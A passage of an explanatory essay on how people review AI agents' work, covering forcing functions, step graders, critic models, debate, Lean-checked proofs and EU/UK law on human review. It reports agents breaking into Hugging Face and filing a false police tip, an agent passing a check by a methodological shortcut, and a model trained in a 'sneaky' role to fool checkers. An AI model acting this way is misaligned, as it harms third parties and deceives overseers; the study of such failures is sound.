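Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions with AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forcing functions reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

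Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to agents' plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Participants rated how ready the work was, then rated it again and wrote feedback. Between the ratings, three groups answered prompts and a fourth got none. The first group picked a step and identified what the AI must have assumed. The second named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The third did both.

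People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful. Using both prompts worked no better than using the assumptions prompt alone.

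Even the advantage over the what-if question is doubtful. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no prompt. In the adjusted analysis, people were also more accurate on tasks with planted errors, whereas in the raw percentages they were less accurate. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the adjusted analysis, which would explain both reversals. If they did, the adjusted results would support the prompt about assumptions, but if they didn't, the prompt may have made feedback less accurate.

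This experiment also didn't test judgment formed in advance, because participants saw the plan and the draft before they answered the prompt. A reviewer of delegated work could make a few notes before opening the report. A parent who wrote down who would need a ticket, and at what age, might think of the toddler before seeing the agent's total.

### Making assumptions and missing evidence visible

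| What the reviewer sees or does | Participants | Speed or effort | Accuracy | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the full record | 12 | Probably faster at finding errors | Almost unchanged | Higher, including when wrong |
| Workflow graph of the finished task | 20 | Review time not reported | 65% correct, compared with 30% | Higher self-rated understanding |
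| Map of suspected errors in the reasoning | 16 | No comparison | Not measured | High ratings, no comparison |
| Editing the plan before the work | 248 | More effort | Helped one flawed plan, harmed good ones | Less confidence in the plan |
| Editing the plan during the work | 16 | Less time inspecting output | No result for errors caught | Users felt more able to steer |
| Identifying the plan's assumptions | 214 | No clear change in effort | No clear gain over no prompt | More people changed their first rating |

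The more promising designs show what is missing, such as an unstated assumption, an absent branch or information the agent looked for and didn't find. Readers are worst at noticing errors of omission, and a list of assumptions gives reviewers explicit statements they can reject. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study liked the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays made the result seem more certain than it was.

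In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers wrote the list by hand. But an agent writing its own list might leave out its assumption about the children if it never considered free admission. Two participants in the third study worried that a short list meant details were missing. To reduce the risk of false reassurance, designers could give a requirement a check mark only when it links to evidence outside the agent's own account, such as the ticket page, and otherwise mark it as unknown.

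Participants also wanted to be able to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work that depended on it. The parent could then correct the number of paying children in the zoo report from two to one and get a new comparison without starting the task again.

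## Using models, tests and formal proof to check the reasoning

The parent has to notice that an assumption is wrong before correcting it and asking for a new comparison. Software can do some of this checking. A second model can look for faults in the report, a test can recompute the total, and for a few kinds of task a program can check a complete proof. Developers first used several of these methods to train models, because they couldn't read every answer themselves.

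### Grading the steps or grading the answer

A developer can train a model to solve problems by rewarding it for reaching the right answer (outcome supervision) or by having someone grade each step (process supervision).

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research nonprofit Ought, argued for supervising the process an AI system uses to reach its results. It observed that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI for the same kind of reason. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unsuitable ones and summarize the rest, and a person could judge each step separately. Supervising the process may be the only option for a thirty-year forecast,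 because the outcome comes too late to learn from. Ought also worried that systems trained on outcomes would learn to do well on the measurement instead of serving its purpose. But it conceded that systems trained on results had beaten more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision on competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained a second model, the grader, on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was right. Each solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Ten steps that are each 95 percent likely to be right give a score of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so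 small doubts about individual steps can substantially lower a long solution's score.

The grader then chose one of many solutions to each of 500 new test problems, and 78.2 percent of its choices had the right answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a grader trained only on final answers. Those two graders had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale using the same solutions for both, and found that grading the steps still worked better.

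The people who labeled the steps had advantages that a reviewer of delegated work usually lacks. They knew the correct final answer, and they had qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 75 percent of practice questions.

Training has since moved largely towards rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that outcome rewards are easy to produce wherever a program can check the answer, though they don't show which step went wrong. It adds that step-by-step rewards are harder to collect and easier to exploit if developers specify them badly. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a step grader is itself a trained model, so it can be biased, and the model in training can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

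Researchers are trying to combine step-level feedback with reliable checks. *VeriGate* adds step-level feedback while keeping the reliable check on the final answer, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the trained grader with programmed checks on each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a grader only for judging final answers correctly, which should lead it to inspect the steps behind them.

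Even a good step grader can check only the steps a model writes down. Rewarding steps that look right can also make written reasoning less informative, for the same reasons, given earlier, that penalizing reasoning developers dislike can.

### Models that look for faults

A critic is a model used to find faults in another model's work. It writes an objection that a person can read and check, rather than giving a score.

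In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries of short texts. In one text, a narrator describes a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. People who could see a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that had been written to mislead.

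The researchers also compared how well a model could detect that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. Even large models seemed to detect problems that they left out of their critiques, so a critique that mentions no problems is weak evidence that the work is sound.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested models as reviewers of model-written code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human reviewer's 63 percent of the time. The models also found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

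In one experiment, people working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone, but caught about the same number of real ones. The human reviewers mostly helped by discarding bad objections, which is useful but less than people usually have in mind when they call for human review.

### Debate and solutions that are easier to check

A critic has no particular reason to look for the strongest argument against an answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that an honest debater can expose a false claim more easily than a dishonest one can defend it.

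Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Two models that could read the story argued for opposing answers and supported them with quotations. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gave debate a harder test by using judges who already had strong views. The judges assessed factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19 after hearing from either two opposing models or a single model. Debate made their judgments more accurate than a single model did, but by at most about ten percentage points overall.

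In the zoo example, a model arguing for day tickets would have a reason to look for free admission, so debate is a more promising way to find omissions than most other checks. But the model would need to search the zoo's website. If both debaters had only the agent's report, neither could quote a rule that the agent never found. Khan's judges had an advantage because the answer was somewhere in the story.

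Developers can also train the model doing the work to make its solutions easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics, using a small model as the checker. They trained a larger model to play both a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. They then retrained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

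People with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training had produced a model that was better at misleading them. The helpful model's solutions were easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to get the right answer.

The researchers could reward correct solutions because grade-school problems have known answers. Without known answers, a developer could reward only the solutions that the checker rates as convincing, including the sneaky ones.

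### What two checks catch together

Suppose a person misses 60 percent of errors and a critic misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, they both miss 18 percent (0.6 × 0.3). But if the critic catches every error the person does, they both miss 30 percent, the same as the critic alone.

Real cases are likely to fall in between, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are contradictions, and the person catches 70 percent of them and the critic 95 percent. The other half are omissions, and the person catches 10 percent of them and the critic 45 percent. Their overall rates are still 40 and 70 percent. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both miss 1.5 percent of the contradictions (0.3 × 0.05) and 49.5 percent of the omissions (0.9 × 0.55), or 25.5 percent of all errors.

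The last column below assumes that the agent makes an error in one task out of five.

| Who checks | Share of errors missed | Faulty results per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 60% | 120 |
| The critic alone | 30% | 60 |
| Both, with independent misses | 18% | 36 |
| Both, when omissions are harder for both | 25.5% | 51 |
| Both, when the critic catches everything the person does | 30% | 60 |

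In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, people and critics together caught about as many bugs as critics alone. This result is closest to the last row. People may have missed the same bugs as the critics, or they may have found others but wrongly discarded some of the critics' correct objections.

Adding more critics has the same problem. Three critics that each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss only 2.7 percent if their misses were independent, but still 30 percent if they all missed the same ones. Models from the same company usually share much of their training text and have similar later training, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both the answers and the critiques, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the answerer. It would presumably have the same gaps too. If neither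 had learned that zoos often let toddlers in free, the critic would have no basis for flagging "four people, so $100 a visit".

It may help to use a different model as the critic, or to give the critic different evidence. A critic that reads the agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's assumptions, as METR's investigating agents seem to have done. The parent could instead give the critic only the original request and access to the zoo's website, have it work out the answer separately, and compare the two answers.

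Somebody still has to check the critic. Saunders and colleagues assume that judging an objection is easier than judging the original work, which is often true. If a critic writes that children under three get in free and links to the rule, the parent can confirm it in a minute. But when a critic reports no problems, the parent has nothing to confirm. A second critic could check the first, but if it also reported no problems, that report would be just as hard to check. People can therefore catch a critic's false alarms fairly well, but they discover its misses only by planting errors, checking some work thoroughly themselves, or suffering the consequences.

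### Tests

A test avoids some of these problems because it checks only the result, so it can catch an error even if the agent's reasoning was unfaithful, unreadable or never written down. For the gym program that ignored refunds, a test could enter a charge and a matching refund and check that the total is $0.

Most tests check only particular cases. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so no one can try them all. As the programming experiment showed, a silent defect can pass the tests because nobody thought of the case that would reveal it.

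Lotz and Wenzel describe how tests change the reviewer's job. SPARK, a system for analyzing tissue images, tested every piece of code an agent wrote by running it on ten sample images, and gave the agent up to three chances to fix errors. This showed whether the code ran and was fast enough, but not whether it measured something medically useful. Lotz and Wenzel conclude that people review fewer individual lines of code but have to decide what counts as correct, including whether an agent's own test checks the right thing.

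### A proof that nobody had to read

A formal proof can cover every case, even when there are infinitely many. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. Both use the products formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column, in every possible way. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is found by adding half of them and subtracting the other half according to a fixed rule. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses a table with the numbers 1 to 9 in order, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

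A table with three rows has six products, but one with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Well-known shortcuts for determinants avoid computing all of these products. Valiant conjectured that permanents have no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For a table with n rows, Claude proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

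2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A shortcut would count as efficient if it needed at most some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Any such power can be written as n^k = 2^(k × log n), with logarithms in base 2. Dividing Claude's exponent by this one gives (c ÷ k) × (log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n grows. So for any k, a large enough table needs more than n^k operations.

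The paper is 70 pages long. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Claude also wrote the proof in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program in Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. It accepts a proof only if every step does, so confident wording can't make up for a missing step.

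No mathematician had checked the paper when Anthropic released it. Experts would normally spend months reading a human-written proof of this importance before relying on it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify both companies' proofs well beyond what journals normally demand. The checker makes it unnecessary to read all 73,000 lines, which at ten words a line would take about 51 hours even at the speed of ordinary prose.

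### What Lean checks, and what it doesn't

When Lean accepts a proof, it guarantees that the formal statement is true, given its definitions. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any proof of it.

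Lean would reject a proof of a false statement, so a more worrying mistake is a statement that is true but weaker than intended. In Valiant's problem, a calculation may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If someone wrote a Lean definition that forbade this, calculations would need more operations, so it would be easier to prove that permanents need many. Lean could accept a proof of this easier theorem, and only a person who read the definition would know that Valiant's question was still open. An agent makes a similar mistake when it answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

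The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement varies. A specialist can judge the two-line version of Fermat's theorem at a glance. But Xena, the blog of a project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes a formal proof of a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones, and he thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had worked.

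A reader also has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper announces. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

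Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the proof as 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he couldn't make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The proof compiled after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had at least one bug, described by its developers in August 2026, that affected what it could guarantee.

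A Lean proof is evidence for a theorem however the model arrived at it, as long as Lean has checked the right statement. People sometimes object that the proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, and Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions one such dispute. A mismatch matters to readers of the paper, but it doesn't make the theorem doubtful. By contrast, a reviewer who relied on the reasons stated in a chain of thought would have to determine whether they were faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

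### What the proof teaches

You can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, and Fortnow had none to offer.

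Experts now face this problem with many AI-written proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, about OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had worked towards for much of her career. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found it read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She asked a model to help her extract the main claims, which were scattered throughout the paper.

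Human readers have made some progress in understanding the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The day after the release, Aaronson said that the two companies' proofs seemed to use similar methods, but he was still working out how they avoided a known obstacle. Fortnow identified the main ingredients of Anthropic's proof and noticed that it used almost none of the algebraic geometry that one long-running research program had developed for the problem.

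Fortnow also explains that the theorem doesn't settle whether P = NP, because ordinary computers can do more with the bits of a number than add and multiply. He thinks that question remains far out of reach. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95 to 96 percent. Lean can't make judgments like these, which a mathematician needs when deciding what to work on next.

This kind of understanding may not matter when a user wants only the result. If an agent proves that a scheduling program never books two classes into one room, the gym's manager doesn't need to know why the proof works. Researchers usually do need to know why a proof works. Aaronson describes a new algorithm whose three human authors, Khanna, Putterman and Song, credit the main ideas entirely to AI. They verified the argument carefully, then simplified it so that other people could learn from it.

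### Tasks without a written criterion

Formal proof works best when someone can state the goal exactly. Even in mathematics, obvious steps can be laborious to write out formally. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses a well-known proof that uses a fact so obvious that he didn't mention it when he explained the proof in 2025. Proving that fact in Lean would be very complicated. But before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a related result he had used as an example of the difficulty, so the effort required is probably falling quickly.

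Many delegated tasks, such as scoring holiday destinations for safety, are harder to check because nobody can say in advance exactly what a correct result would be. Lotz and Wenzel give a medical example. A hospital can test a laboratory analyzer against reference samples and then use it without rechecking every result, because the machine always does the same job. An agent gets a different task each time, and once it combines information from several databases or clinical systems, a program has no fixed criterion for marking its conclusion right or wrong.

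Tests can still check parts of such work. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet's totals add up, that its dates fall in June and that every link opens. But Lotz and Wenzel report that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations point to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the specific claim. Those citations would pass a test that only opened the link. A critic could help by comparing each claim with its source, but its judgment could also be wrong.

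For the zoo, someone could write the criterion as "the cheapest option for this family under the zoo's rules". To turn this into a test, they would have to look up the rules, and would probably discover the free ticket before running it. Formal proof doesn't help without the rules. Lean would accept a proof that the pass saves $40 if four people pay $100 a visit, because that statement is true whether or not this family would pay $100.

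*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers of step graders have to estimate this from how the task eventually turns out. This limits process supervision on the tasks it was supposed to help with, those whose results nobody can check in time. If a decision takes ten years to prove right or wrong, developers have almost no outcomes to train a grader on.

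## What the law counts as human review and who is responsible

When nobody can test an agent's conclusion, organizations often rely on a person to approve it. For some decisions the law also calls for a person to take part, and a quick approval may not count as taking part. Suppose an officer in a public benefits office receives a 40-page report from an agent, recommending that the office end a woman's housing support because she failed to declare some income. The report cites her bank records and the relevant rules, and the officer approves the recommendation after two minutes.

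Whether reviewing an AI agent's reasoning legally counts as human review depends partly on where it happens. In Europe, the most relevant laws are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

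This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, but Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to check each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

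The organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

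The two articles cover most of what meaningful human review needs. Article 14 deals with information, and Article 26 with skill and authority. Neither mentions time, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of the "necessary support", since training doesn't help an officer who has two minutes to review 40 pages.

Neither article applies yet. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk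 systems, on quality management.

Annex III includes uses of AI in hiring, education, law enforcement and public benefits, but not every system in the fields it covers is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate individuals. The benefits office therefore probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that its agent only prepares the officer's decision.

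These rules don't cover most everyday delegation. Comparing zoo tickets isn't a high-risk use, and the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The rules usually don't cover an employee who asks an agent to write code or compare suppliers either.

Even where the rules apply, it may be hard to tell whether oversight works. Companies often point to an organizational chart as evidence, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart shows who is supposed to review the work, but not whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't suit requirements such as staying aware of automation bias. An inspector can easily confirm that reviewers attended a training course,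 but would need an experiment to find out whether they notice errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is the right target, because automation bias also depends on the system's design and on working conditions. The programming experiment partly supports their doubts, because participants missed most of the silent defects despite being warned about the limits of the automatic checks.

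### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or ending housing support would normally have such effects. An organization can fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

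The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a person who approves everything. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

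By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision itself if officers nearly always follow it. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the court wanted to avoid a gap in which the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA didn't have to. That gap doesn't arise when a benefits office runs its own agent, but a court would still have to decide how much the officer contributed to the decision.

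The UK now has a similar test in statute. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator gives more practical detail in its guidance on AI, which was written before the Act. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, take other factors into account, and be able to go against it. Routinely applying recommendations isn't enough.

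| Law | Decisions covered | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Decisions made with high-risk AI systems | Competent people who can understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | One of three legal grounds, plus safeguards | May 2018 |
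| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | February 2026 |

The UK rules are looser than the EU's because they generally permit solely automated decisions as long as these safeguards are in place. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

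### Forty pages in two minutes

At 500 words a page, the agent's report is 20,000 words and would take about 84 minutes to read at an average speed. In two minutes, the officer could have read about 476 words, just under one page.

That doesn't settle whether the officer reviewed the case properly, because the officer may have interviewed the woman the day before or gone straight to the one bank entry the recommendation depends on. An officer who checked that entry against the original record may have reviewed the case better than one who read all 40 pages but looked at nothing else.

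A court or regulator would therefore ask what the officer looked at besides the agent's report, and whether the woman had a chance to explain the money. It would also ask what training the officer had, whether they could reject a recommendation without asking a manager or missing a target, and how many reports they had to review. An office that sends each officer 100 reports in an eight-hour day allows less than five minutes for each, and would struggle to argue that it expected a real review.

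The rejection rate would be relevant but harder to interpret, because 500 approvals in a row could result from a good agent or a careless officer. Testing officers with planted errors would give an office much better evidence than an organizational chart would.

If the review were only nominal, the decision would count as solely automated under the GDPR and would be unlawful unless one of the three grounds applied. In the UK, the office could probably still make the decision this way, but it would owe the woman the safeguards in the table. Under the AI Act, a regulator would look at the system's design and the office's arrangements as a whole, and one hasty approval wouldn't by itself prove a violation.

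In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a similar dispute. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. The ruling put the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because a driver cannot find out what a reviewer in another country did.

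### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate, because a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it.

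The second problem could leave people worse off. Suppose an office makes mistakes in 5 percent of its decisions. It would not replace its staff with an agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time, but it adopts one because it assumes officers will catch most of the errors. If they catch only 40 percent of them, the office gets 6 percent of its final decisions wrong, which is more than before.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would be slow, but the benefits office could start by testing its officers on old cases with known errors.

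The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on the person closest to an automated system. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of operators. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the operator had some power to prevent the crash. Still, Uber had given one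 person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove well.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

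The researchers discovered the shortcut when they examined how the agent had reached its result. The case is evidence against checking only outputs, but it is also an example of a human review that succeeded. These reviewers knew the correct method, had the records, and had time because evaluating agents was their job. The benefits officer might have none of these. The report describes individual cases and doesn't estimate how often reviewers succeed or fail. Passi also helped write two of the papers on oversight discussed earlier, including the one by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement between the report and those papers isn't independent confirmation.

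Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it does, and can control it. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval buttons, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. To illustrate the difficulty, Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

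They recommend that developers link each result to the work that produced it, help users set limits before an agent starts, and choose what to show according to the task and the user. Organizations that use agents should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. They should also secure access to records after an incident, arrange for independent review, and supervise agents at several levels so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on the user. These proposals are reasonable, but they cost money, and an organization that bought an agent to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for them.

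### What a named reviewer can still do

The programmers in the earlier experiment fixed 39 percent of the silent defects. If officers caught errors at that rate, and an agent made 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations, 78 people would avoid a wrong decision. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that there is no evidence that human oversight works.

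Making a person responsible may also improve their work. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from automation bias than those who didn't. This result from a student laboratory may not apply to officers with a queue of cases, and the effect might fade with repetition. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who expects to explain a decision will examine it more carefully.

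A named officer also helps the woman. She can explain that the money was a transfer from her own savings, and the officer has the authority to correct the decision that day. Without such an officer, she might have to persuade the office that its whole system is faulty.

But this defense applies only to reviewers who have real authority and enough time. If an officer were given 100 reports a day, threatening to punish mistakes would make the officer more anxious but wouldn't help them read 20,000 words any faster.

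### Reasons that nobody can examine

Even a diligent officer may not know why the agent made its recommendation. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. Their main demand is that developers not make AI more capable by making it harder to examine. They wrote in November 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

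Accountability often depends on why someone acted as well as what they did, because the law treats a deliberate act differently from an accident. Access to the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's agents helped METR's investigators form a view of why the agents acted as they did. If the agents had written down less of their reasoning, the investigators would have had to infer the motives from the actions.

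The agent's reasons also matter in ordinary decisions. Ending the woman's support may be lawful if the agent recommended it because of undeclared income, but discriminatory if her nationality influenced the recommendation, even though the 40 pages never mention nationality. In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A plausible explanation written afterwards may not meet that standard.

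Nobody can read a human official's mind either, so courts look at documents, conduct and patterns across many cases. Agents are easier to investigate in one respect, because an investigator can run the same case hundreds of times with only the nationality changed. This works only if the office has kept the inputs and still has access to the same version of the model. The test is also more reliable for showing whether nationality tends to affect recommendations than whether it affected a particular one.

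O'Keefe and Winter had already argued for a broader remedy, designing agents to obey human laws, in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines these as agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The accompanying policy proposal would legally require agents to be law-following in certain settings. Readable reasoning would make the requirement easier to enforce. An action trace might show that an agent opened the woman's medical file, but not whether it was looking for her address or for a reason to reject her claim.

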